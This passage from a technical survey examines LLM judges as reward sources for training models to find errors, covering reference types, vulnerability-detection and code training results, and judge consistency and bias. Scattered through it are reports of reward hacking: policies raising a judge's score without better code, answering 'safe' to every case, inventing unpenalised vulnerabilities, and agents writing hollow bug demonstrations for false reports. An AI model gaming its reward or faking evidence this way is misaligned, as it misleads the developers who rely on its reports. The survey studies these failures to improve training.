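Choosing a judge that is good at mathematics doesn't solve the problem. Across the eleven models, on 31 doctoral-exam problems, those better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with balanced F1 (0.21). Accepting invalid proofs is also a common fault. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model that Kong and colleagues later trained, rejected just 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid ones.

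### Where a reference can come from

Four kinds of reference are in use, and each establishes something different.

| Reference | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | One error in a known place | Whether anything else is wrong |
| Expert's notes | The errors an expert found, with reasons | Errors the expert missed |
| Known repair | One real error and its cause | Any other error |
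| Executable check | That a particular input gives a wrong result | The cause, and errors that no program can test |

Planting errors is the easiest way to get many exact references to check reports against. *TRACE* (2026) inserts a cause into data, keeps it as a hidden label and rewards an agent for naming it, with no annotator or judge. Naming the wrong cause earns no credit for attribution. But the reward doesn't depend on the agent's evidence, so a lucky guess with invented evidence scores as well as a real investigation.

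*AgenTracer* (2025) also inserts faults, in this case into the work of AI agents, and gives the policy a larger reward the closer its answer is to the faulty step. This makes learning easier at first, but it rewards the policy for flagging a correct step next to the faulty one. Trace C, which is one step off, would get partial credit.

A planted error must be a real one, which tests can confirm. In *WitnessGym* (2026), a model that inserts a bug into software must make a fixed test command fail because of that bug, without changing the tests. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) makes one small change to a correct program, such as swapping a comparison sign, and keeps the changed program only if it fails a hidden test that the original passes. This produced 7,358 bugs from 726 programming problems.

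Models may still learn less from planted errors than from natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that planted multiplication errors covered nearly all the mistakes that models actually make, but training on them still did not teach the models to correct themselves. This shows that realistic errors are not always enough, although correcting one's own work isn't the same as reviewing someone else's.

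Expert notes are the best reference for errors in reasoning that no program can test, but they are expensive, and Kong and colleagues had only about 2,000 for training. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of long solutions with expert notes on their errors, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. For some of these sets, models inserted the flaws and experts reviewed or rewrote them. Recchia and colleagues wanted the notes because most earlier research tested whether a judge reached the right verdict, not whether it had found the real problem.

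If the notes give an error's location, a rule can sometimes replace the judge. Zhang and colleagues had their image verifier draw a box around each error, then scored the box by its overlap with the correct one. This worked as well as having a language model compare written explanations (67.1% and 67.0% for one model), and computing the reward took about a thousandth of the time. The method suits images better than arguments, because two people can object to the same sentence for different reasons.

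Repairs to real software provide references on a larger scale. *From SFT to RL* uses nearly 20,000 examples from 775 projects, each a piece of code from before or after a security repair. But a repair shows only that one vulnerability existed and was removed. If the policy reports a different vulnerability in repaired code, the study counts this as correct, because nobody knows whether the report is true. A policy can therefore invent such vulnerabilities without being penalized. Counting these reports as false would be no better, because some are probably real. *PROBE* (2026) finds that coding agents discover different bugs from those that maintainers fix.

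It also matters which model sees the reference. *From SFT to RL* compared two ways of preparing traces for fine-tuning. In one, the model writing the traces saw the description of the vulnerability. In the other, the judge-based selection described earlier, it saw only the code. Judge-based selection tripled the share of code pairs that the trained model got right. Showing the description taught the trained model to cite vulnerabilities that were not in the code, presumably because its training traces contained facts that could not be worked out from the code.

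Running code can verify some reported errors without a judge's opinion. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a policy that calls a program faulty must supply an input that proves it. A checker runs both the suspect program and the original on that input. The report counts only if the original works and the suspect program crashes, times out or gives a different result. An invented bug in a correct program always earns 0. Calling a program correct earns 0.3 whether or not it is, so an unsure policy can earn more by doing that than by reporting a bug.

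Running the code would also catch a common kind of hallucinated bug. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when critics object to correct solutions to programming problems, they typically trace the code incorrectly and then justify the wrong result. A judge that reads the critic's account may repeat the mistake, but running the code would show what it actually does.

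However, a program can pass its tests and still contain errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear, so repeating the tests doesn't help. A quick audit of the tests before training predicted fairly well which tasks would have this problem (a rank correlation of 0.80).

Models can also fake an executable check if they write it themselves. *AnyPoC* (2026) gave coding agents true and false bug reports and asked for a program that demonstrates each bug, or a statement that this is impossible. Two ordinary agents rejected only 4% and 15% of the false reports. For the rest, they wrote plausible demonstrations that proved nothing. Two versions of AnyPoC, a system designed for this task, rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports.

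*PROBE* has strict rules about what counts as a demonstration. The agent must first identify the most likely reason its report is false, such as a check elsewhere in the code that blocks the bad input, then write a test that would fail if that reason were correct. The test must also start from a command or function that a real user would call. Feeding a bad value directly to the suspect function doesn't count, because the rest of the program might never pass it that value.

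## Does training on judge scores improve reasoning?

Training a policy on a judge's score plus a check of the final answer usually improves it by a few points over training on the check alone. Results for judge scores used alone are more mixed, and several experiments found no gain or a loss. How the policy is evaluated also matters. A policy can't pass tests just by pleasing a judge, but tests don't show whether its reasoning improved. A second judge can assess the reasoning but may share the first judge's mistakes.

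### Vulnerability detection

Vulnerability detection is the closest published match to this recipe, because training rewards the policy for correctly identifying errors. *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL* both train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They test the policy on pairs of code versions, one from before a security fix and one from after.

In *VULPO*, the judge reads the policy's analysis and a checklist drawn from the vulnerability's public description and its repair. The reward is

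R = 0.4 + 0.2l + 0.4e if the verdict is right, and −0.4 if it is wrong,

where l is the mark for locating the relevant code and e the mark for the explanation, each 0, 0.5 or 1. On vulnerable code, the verdict is right only if the analysis names the target vulnerability. On repaired code, it is right unless the analysis claims that this vulnerability is still there. A badly formatted output loses 0.2.

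A wrong verdict therefore scores −0.4, a right verdict alone 0.4 and a complete analysis 1.0. Rescaled to run from zero to ten, these scores would be 0, 5.7 and 10. The researchers subtract the group's mean from each score but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the gaps between scores stay the same size. They then multiply the result by two weights. One increases the influence of vulnerable code relative to repaired code, and the other increases the influence of examples on which few of the eight traces succeed.

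The table compares the results. The last two columns come from adding up the paper's categories of paired outcomes.

| Model | Reward | Both versions right | Finds the vulnerability in vulnerable code | Still reports it in repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | None | 7.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on selected traces | None | 15.0% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| MARCO | Right verdict | 11.5% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
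| *From SFT to RL* | Judge's graded score | 21.1% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| *VULPO* | Judge's graded score, with weights | 22.6% | 28.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the judge itself | None | 22.2% | 26.4% | 6.8% |

MARCO is an earlier method that rewards only the yes-or-no verdict. The researchers had to rebuild it, so their version's result may understate how well the original performs.

After training, the policy performed as well as its judge, a model about 30 times its size. This is possible because the judge had a checklist during training that the policy lacked.

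The weights account for a smaller part of the gain. Without them, the policy got 19.9% of pairs right. Either weight alone added less than a point, but the two together added 2.7 points. Chance may have contributed to this strange pattern.

### Why rewarding the verdict failed

*From SFT to RL* compared four rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Right yes-or-no answer | Worse than before reinforcement learning |
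| Category | Right type of weakness, or a closely related one | Collapse: the policy called nearly everything safe |
| Root cause | The judge finds that the stated cause matches the real one | Improvement |
| Graded checklist | The judge's marks for verdict, location and explanation | Faster improvement |

The category reward collapsed because half of it is much easier to earn than the other half. On vulnerable code, the policy has to name the right type of weakness, but on repaired code it only has to say that the code is safe. It can therefore easily collect half the reward by saying "safe" every time.

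The verdict reward has a different problem, because it also rewards correct guesses. In a sample of 400 analyses by the untrained Qwen3-4B, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable, but only about 15 of those gave the right root cause, by my calculation from the study's percentages. All 138 would have earned the reward. Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning still holds here in principle, but the reward mostly reinforces guesswork.

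The policy got about 19% of pairs right with the root-cause reward, which is either +1 or −1, and 21.1% with the graded checklist. The difference gives a rough idea of what a graded score adds, but the study did not present these numbers as a controlled comparison, so other settings may explain some of it.

The judge's labels were less useful for offline training. Training on preference pairs that the judge had picked from the fine-tuned model's analyses reached only 16.9%. However, all the fine-tuning and preference runs together took only about 16 GPU-hours, compared with about 384 for reinforcement learning.

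The result also depended on how much the policy was fine-tuned beforehand. Without fine-tuning, it rarely wrote a correct analysis and so had little to learn from. With five passes over the fine-tuning data instead of three, its final result was 9% lower in relative terms, apparently because its traces had become too similar.

Discarding examples that looked hopeless or trivial also lowered the result, from 18.8% to 16.0%. The policy learns nothing from a group in which every trace scores the same, but the filter measured difficulty before reinforcement learning began, and some examples that looked hopeless then presumably became solvable later. The filter also dropped pairs on which the policy never got both versions right, even if it sometimes got one right and could have learned from that.

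### Who measured these gains

GPT-OSS-120B both supplied the reward and graded the final test, so the policy might have learned only to produce answers that this judge scores highly. To check, both studies regraded the results with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which was not used in training. For *VULPO*, the share of pairs graded correct fell only from 22.6% to 22.3%. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

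This is good evidence that the policy didn't just exploit one judge's quirks, but weaker evidence that it didn't exploit mistakes both judges would make, such as accepting a fluent explanation that mentions everything in the reference.

The two studies also share authors, a base model, a judge and most of their baseline results, so they are closer to one finding than to two independent ones. *VULPO* adds a test on vulnerabilities repaired after the models' training data ended. The rankings are similar, but the test has only 31 pairs.

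### More real vulnerabilities, and more false alarms

Training also made the policy report more vulnerabilities that were no longer there. *VULPO* found 28.0% of real vulnerabilities, up from 17.3% for the fine-tuned model, but it still reported the old vulnerability in 11.6% of repaired code, up from 5.4%. With equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired examples, the precision of these reports falls from 76% to 71%. GPT-OSS-120B finds nearly as many vulnerabilities as *VULPO* with just over half as many false alarms.

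The reward explains at least some of this. In the notation used earlier for the pens rubric, a complete and correct analysis earns H = c = 1, and a miss or a false alarm earns m = h = −0.4. The threshold for reporting is therefore 0.5. Multiplying the training signal on vulnerable code by a weight w lowers it to

1 / (1 + w),

or 0.33 if w is 2. So the weight encourages the policy to report vulnerabilities that are probably not there.

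The researchers had a good reason for this. The untrained model missed the target vulnerability 91% of the time, and a policy like that needs a reward for reporting anything at all. Raising the weight improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Still, the best-documented success in this area shifted the balance in the opposite direction from a penalty on hallucinated errors.

These false alarms are only one kind of hallucinated error. Inventing a different vulnerability never lowers the policy's mark for the verdict, though on repaired code the policy may lose the marks for explanation. The judge couldn't do much better, because the published prompt includes the checklist and the analysis but not the code. These results don't show whether training made the policy invent more vulnerabilities of other kinds.

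### Code that has to pass tests

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge score to improve code generation and measured the result with tests. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, writes its reasoning and then a program. The judge, a trained reward model of the same size, reads the problem and the reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 1.

To train the reward model, they had a larger model write reasoning for a set of coding problems, then produce improved and degraded versions. A degraded version might contain a factual error or skip a logical step. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher. On one of their benchmarks, it ranked 62.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.7% for the same model trained on numerical scores.

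Leaving out a small reward for formatting, the policy earns

1 + s if the program passes every test, and 0 if it doesn't,

where s is the reward model's score. This is a gate like the one described earlier, with one difference. Because passing is worth a full point by itself, the worst-reasoned program that works always beats the best-reasoned program that fails. The score also keeps training going when all the traces in a group pass, since tests alone would give them the same reward.

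| Model | Average on coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.4 |
| Reward for passing tests | 54.9 |
| Reward for passing tests, plus gated reasoning score | 58.5 |

The policy trained with the reasoning score did better on eight of the nine measures in this average and tied on the ninth. It also wrote 23% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain.

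Fan and colleagues also tried the method in other settings, with smaller samples. When they used the same reward model to train Qwen3-4B, it scored 36.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.5% when trained with tests alone. This implies that it solved 60 of 166 problems instead of 54. In mathematics, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0 to 51.5, but most of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the policy solved ten of 30 problems instead of eight. On MATH500, the largest of the three, the two policies tied at 83.0%.

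Adding the reasoning score for every program, including those that failed, gave the worst results of the designs compared, because the policy learned to raise the score without writing better code. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate, which added the score only for programs that passed every test.

The reward helped even though the judge was poor. The judge's accuracy was 62.6% on 219 pairs of real reasoning that people had checked, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 50% for random guessing. One likely reason the reward still helped is that random mistakes weaken a training signal without reversing it, and that the gate kept this judge from doing much damage.

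### Scoring traces without the right answer

The method in Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, needs no reference at all. It scores a trace on three dimensions:

- Confidence is how probable the policy itself considers the words of the trace and the answer.
- Relevance is how well the trace fits the question, any supplied documents and the answer, according to a ranking model with 8 billion parameters.
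- Coherence is a quality score from a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

The weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the large reward model supplies most of the score.

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 20 responses to each prompt and trained it on preference pairs. One version paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, whether or not their answers were right. The baseline paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. Training on the scored pairs gave better results on all 19 benchmarks, measured mostly by exact matching of answers. On MATH500, for example, the version trained on scored pairs got 48.4% and the baseline got 43.4%.

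The comparison favours the scored pairs because they are the best and worst of 20 responses, while the other pairs are chosen at random. The gain is harder to interpret because scored pairs also helped when both responses in every pair had wrong answers. Training on them gave 48.4% on MATH500, compared with 40.0% for random pairs. The policy may have learned better reasoning habits from the 70-billion-parameter reward model, such as staying on topic and finishing its arguments, without learning much about which conclusions are correct.

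Their second experiment used live rewards with GRPO. They trained three models and reported eight benchmarks for each.

| Reward | Better than answer-only reward | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-style score alone | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| Score plus answer reward | 22 | 1 | 1 |

The combination was safer. With the score alone, Llama did worse on MATH500 (38.0%, against 40.8% for the answer reward), on a test of predicting what code does, and on a set of hard science questions.

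However, the baseline in this experiment was weak. Rewarding answers improved Qwen3-8B only from 73.2% to 73.8% on MATH500, and made it worse on the science questions. The score might have had a smaller advantage over a better-tuned answer reward.

### Giving the judge a list of known mistakes

A prompted judge might do better with a list of errors to check for. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, build such a list from a model's failures. They give a language model traces that ended in wrong answers, with the right answers where available, and ask it what went wrong. Each entry has a short description of the error, a keyword, and instructions for recognising the error in a new trace. A list for one subject has about 250 entries.

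That is too many to check at once, so the judge works in two stages. It first summarises the trace, leaving out abandoned ideas that had no effect on the answer, and picks the keywords that apply. It then checks only the entries under those keywords. If any entry matches, the trace counts as wrong.

This judge can score reasoning on a new problem without being given the right answer. Weir and colleagues report that the list made judges up to 11.6% more accurate at predicting whether a trace would end in a wrong answer, mainly because they caught more errors. Using this judge as the reward in training improved accuracy on difficult subjects by 45% over using an ordinary prompted judge. A Qwen3-4B policy trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained on checked answers, with less than a fifth as many of those answers.

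So the list seems to be an easily obtained substitute for a reference, but no better than one. It also makes the judge more likely to find errors, by design. One false match with an entry is enough to fail a sound trace, and a judge that reviews reports of errors could hallucinate errors of its own in the same way.

### Better reasoning with the same answers

Training on a judge's score sometimes improves the reasoning with almost no change in answer accuracy. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about images. They noticed that under an answer-only reward, the model's reasoning increasingly failed to support its answers. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11, but the model gives the correct answer, 10.

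They compared the answer-only reward with three additions to it. The first was a model that marks each step of the reasoning as right or wrong. The second was gpt-oss-20b as a prompted judge, which scored each trace from 0 to 1 based on descriptions of the score levels. In the third, the same judge was given all the traces with right answers together and ranked them. The judge received the question, reasoning and answer as text, but not the image.

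| Reward | Right answers | Right answers that the reasoning doesn't support | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer plus step-by-step marks | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer plus judge's score | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer plus judge's ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The first column of results shows how many answers were correct, based on exact checking. A judge model decided whether the reasoning supported the answer. Scoring each trace separately made almost no difference to accuracy (53.8% and 53.6%), but it removed about three-quarters of the unsupported answers that remained under the answer-only reward. This judge would therefore be useful to someone who has to rely on the explanations, but not to someone who only wants correct answers.

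The ranking improved both measures. For a trace that ties with c others and beats b, among n traces with right answers, its raw score is

(b + c/2) / (n − 1),

minus the average for the group. If four traces have right answers and the judge puts one first, two level and one last, they get +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 on top of the 1 point for a right answer. Even the last still gets 0.5, more than any trace with a wrong answer. And if the judge finds them all equally good, it can say so, which avoids the problem with forced rankings described earlier.

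Jia and colleagues think that comparing traces side by side is easier than giving each one an absolute score. That is plausible, but this experiment changes two things at once, because the ranking also leaves out traces with wrong answers, while the separate scoring includes them.

### Experiments that found no gain

The step-by-step marks in that table erased nearly all the accuracy gained from the answer reward. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the policy's writing drifting away from the kind of text the step-marking model was trained to judge. The step-marking model helped early in training but less later.

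*Stepwise Think-Critique* found no robust gain from using critiques of individual steps as a reward. RA-MSD, which combines judge scores from seven channels, did no better than plain GRPO on held-out accuracy. In TraceLift, training with a prompted judge that gave nearly every trace full marks did slightly worse than training with a reward for success alone.

These systems failed for different reasons, but their failures suggest that a more detailed score is not necessarily better. Seven scores help only if they contain information about correctness that the answer check lacks.

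### What the successful systems have in common

Most of the successful systems tie the judge's score to something more reliable than its opinion. *VULPO* uses the known vulnerability, *ReCode* uses a set of tests, and the ranking by Jia and colleagues uses the right answer. All three also guarantee that a trace with the right outcome gets a higher reward than one with the wrong outcome, so the judge can only choose among traces with the right outcome. Kong and colleagues' proof verifier follows the same pattern, and it gained 2.6 points when they rewarded reasons as well as verdicts.

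Wang and colleagues are the main exception, since their score works without an answer, but they too got their most consistent results by adding the answer reward back.

The policy also has to succeed some of the time, because a gate gives it nothing to learn from when every trace in a group fails, however informative the judge's scores would have been. This is why fine-tuning came first in the vulnerability studies. It also means that the designs with the best record give up one of the main advantages of a zero-to-ten score, that it could distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

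All the policies here have at most 8 billion parameters, and some of the judges are many times larger. It isn't clear how much training on a judge's scores would improve a policy as capable as the judge. I expect the reference would matter more in that case, because it would be the judge's main advantage over the policy.

### The penalty has not had its own test

None of these experiments varies only the penalty for hallucinated errors. *VULPO* removes the marks for explanation, then those for location, and finds that the explanation marks help most. It also gives vulnerable examples more weight, which changes the balance between false alarms and misses but doesn't test the false-alarm penalty by itself.

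Two systems described earlier come closer. *SCOP* compared several penalties, but its definition of a hallucination includes missed errors. *PaperCritic* lost precision without the precision term in its reward, which is the best sign so far that a reward has to discourage false reports explicitly. But precision falls gradually as false claims accumulate, while this recipe scores a trace close to zero for a single false claim.

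A proper test would train several policies on the same flawed and clean material with the same judge, changing only the score for a hallucinated error. Someone would then count false reports and missed errors separately, using a reliable reference. The pairs of vulnerable and repaired code would almost work for this, but the judge would need to see the code, and someone would have to check which of the other vulnerabilities reported by the policy are real.

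## How reliable and how biased are judges' scores?

A penalty for hallucinated errors helps only if the judge applies it to the right traces. Researchers mostly test judges on fixed outputs, which no policy has learned to tailor to the judge. Judges make many mistakes even on these outputs, and some kinds of mistake damage a group-relative signal much more than others.

### What each kind of error does to the signal

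Suppose a trace deserves a score of q. The score it receives is roughly

s = q + a + bx + e,

where a is the judge's general leniency, x is an irrelevant feature of the trace, such as its length, and b is how much the judge favours that feature. The last term, e, is random error, which changes each time the judge scores the trace. If a differs between two judges, they are poorly calibrated with each other, and a 7 from one may mean the same as a 5 from the other. If b isn't zero, the judge is biased, and other judges may well share the bias.

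A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change GRPO's updates, so a has no effect. The term bx cancels out only if x is the same for every trace, and the random error e remains. The table shows the effect on four traces that deserve scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4.

| Judge's error | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6, 6, 4 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Every score is two points too low | 6, 4, 4, 2 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
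| A second judge, two points harsher, scores the first two traces | 6, 4, 6, 4 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| The last trace gets three extra points for length | 8, 6, 6, 7 | +1.51, −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 |
| The middle two scores are off by one point at random | 8, 7, 5, 4 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

Poor calibration is harmless if one judge scores every trace in a group, but it becomes a serious problem if a developer divides the group between judges. Random error makes the training signal noisier but tends to cancel out over many groups, because it favours different traces each time. A bias towards length favours long traces in every group, so the policy can learn to write longer ones. Adding a second judge doesn't help if it shares the bias.

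### Scoring the same output again

Judges are most consistent when the question is narrow. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a judge evaluated each of ten reasoning traces ten times, and its verdicts on whether a trace met each rubric item agreed 98.3% of the time.

Overall ratings are less stable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models judge answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, three times each. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response, and even the best models departed from their most common rating about a quarter of the time. Judges are also inconsistent when choosing between two responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed their choices about 14% of the time on average,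 and one of them did so 56% of the time on a reasoning question.

Group-relative training depends on the judge ranking the attempts within a group consistently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) comes close to testing this. A judge scored eight successive attempts to transcribe each of 39 tables, and scored every attempt three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts, but the judge put the same attempt or attempts on top all three times for only 41% of the tables. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and three random rankings would average 0.33. Tied scores can also lower W, so the rankings were probably less random than that suggests, but a policy can't learn anything from tied scores.

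Attempts at the same task are often similar, so small inconsistencies in a judge's scores can change their ranking. Suppose the scores' random error has a variance of 1. If the true scores on a varied benchmark have a variance of 9, real differences account for 9/10 of the variation in the judge's scores. If the true scores in a group of similar attempts have a variance of 1, real differences account for only half. A consistency figure from a varied benchmark is therefore likely to overstate how reliably the judge will rank attempts during training.

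### Harsh judges and generous ones

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated these kinds of error by having twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most generous model scored essays 30 points higher than human markers did, and the harshest scored them 189 points lower. Yet all the models' scores correlated about equally with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores, so it can't show which judge is harsh.

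The next table divides up most of the variation in the models' scores.

| Source of variation | Variance | Does it affect a group scored by one judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays that the judges agree on | 13,716 | Yes |
| Some judges are harsher than others | 4,048 | No |
| One judge consistently likes or dislikes a particular essay | 3,471 | Yes |
| The same judge gives the same essay a different score | 1,877 | Yes |

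Averaging three scores from one judge reduces the last variance to about 626 but does not change the 3,471. Only adding different judges reduces that. Neither method removes mistakes that all the judges share, because these are part of the first row. The modest correlations with human scores suggest that such mistakes are common, although the human scores came from websites for practice essays and also contain errors.

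Sunkavalli found that sampling scores at a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model.

A judge's harshness still matters when developers filter traces by a threshold score. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its average score with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. Updates can also shift a judge's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who switches versions halfway through collecting traces would in effect apply two different thresholds.

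### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A judge can identify an error correctly and still take off too few points. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams, using a reference solution and a marking scheme that awarded points step by step. The models also marked 224 solutions that other language models had written in the style of students.

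| Judge | Exact score, student work | Off by two points or more, student work | Off by two points or more, model-written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker graded 50 of the student answers, gave the same score as the first marker on 82% of them, and never differed by two points.

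In one case, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14 because most of the later work was about the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same mistake as a major error but gave 11 points, crediting later steps that followed logically from the mistake. In another case, it noted that a student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence and had summed a series incorrectly, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

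Of Gemini's 64 large disagreements with the experts, 26 were mainly about how many points to deduct for an error. Another 20 involved logical gaps that Gemini marked too leniently, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. But eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges were harsher than the human markers.

A judge could make the same mistake with a hallucinated error, correctly finding that the reported error doesn't exist but giving the trace a 5 because the rest of the analysis is careful. It is safer to have the judge only identify the outcome and a program assign the score, as described earlier.

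Mao and colleagues did not test that design, but the simpler remedies they tried did little. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring it increased its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%, and with a vote among several agents the rate was 31.2%. Even with two marked examples for the same problem, the best judges gave the exact score less than 40% of the time. All of these judges had a reference, so a reference can help a judge recognise an error, as with VerifierBench, without showing how many points to deduct for it.

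The lower error rates on model-written work are more relevant to training, because a policy's traces are also model-written. These error rates are still well above the human rate.

### Planted errors in formal proofs

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so there is no doubt about which verdict is right. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct Lean proofs with attempts at the same theorems that contain one of five kinds of fault. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the correct proof both times to get the pair right. Guessing independently in each order would get 25% of pairs right.

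| Fault | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% |
| Comments that defend the faulty reasoning | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code in place of a proof | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% |
| A mistake typical of language models | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% |
| A long, sophisticated-looking argument that fails | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% |

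Selene and CompassJudger, two models trained specifically to judge, easily detected proofs in the wrong language but did badly when they had to follow the argument. CompassJudger gave the same verdict in both orders for 76% of pairs, but that verdict was correct for only 35% of all pairs. It therefore chose the faulty proof both times in about 41% of pairs, which is worse than changing its verdict with the order.

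Claude Opus 4.5 helped write all the faulty proofs, so its lead may partly come from familiarity with them. Newer models may do much better. The large differences between kinds of fault are probably the more lasting result, because a judge can have high average accuracy and still almost never catch one kind of fault.

### Why the order of outputs matters less here

Requiring a judge to choose correctly in both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to favour an output because it comes first or second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 69.7%.

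Position bias between traces can't arise when a judge reads one trace at a time, because the judge has no other trace to compare it with. The prompt still presents the problem, the reference and the trace in some order, but the order is the same for the whole group. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly when it scored each proof separately. A judge that ranks a whole group of traces in a single prompt, as in AgentTune and the image experiments by Jia and colleagues, can still show position bias, so developers who use that method should at least shuffle the traces.

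### Planted errors in scientific papers

A judge that checks a policy's complaints without a reference needs to be good at reviewing the material itself. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested this skill with 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The next table gives the share of these errors that each of five systems found when given detailed reviewing instructions.

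| System | Citations, astrophysics | Numbers, astrophysics | Mathematics, astrophysics | All types, astrophysics | All types, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.8% | 45.2% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
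| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with mandatory checks. The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. With one-sentence instructions, Gemini found only 11.9% of the errors in the astrophysics papers.

The study also found that, on clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' definite complaints were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. A judge with similar weaknesses would often confirm false complaints about mathematics, which would make a penalty on hallucinated errors less reliable in mathematical work.

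Skepthical had low false-alarm rates in both fields (2.8% and 4.0%), but its own mathematics module classified which mathematical complaints were false, so the comparison may favour it. The rate alone can also be misleading, so developers would benefit from checking the number of false complaints too. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made fewer false complaints about the machine-learning papers (9 instead of 12), but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because it made far fewer complaints overall.

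In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the judge's task more directly by inserting invented claims, such as a false complaint that a paper lacks a comparison, into human-written reviews. Four existing fact-checking systems did no better than chance at telling which reviews contained them. A language model given relevant passages from the paper and a few worked examples did much better, classifying 82% of individual sentences correctly. Fine-tuning on such reviews also helped substantially. Checking a complaint against a long technical paper seems to be a separate skill from the general fact-checking the four systems were built for.

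### How much tools help

Tools helped Claude most with errors that a short program can check. In astrophysics, they raised its detection rate by 16 points for errors in mathematics and 12 points for errors in numbers. They made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers contained fewer statements that a program could check.

A model with access to tools may not use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude had the same tools but ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers. Even with the detailed instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical always downloads cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude.

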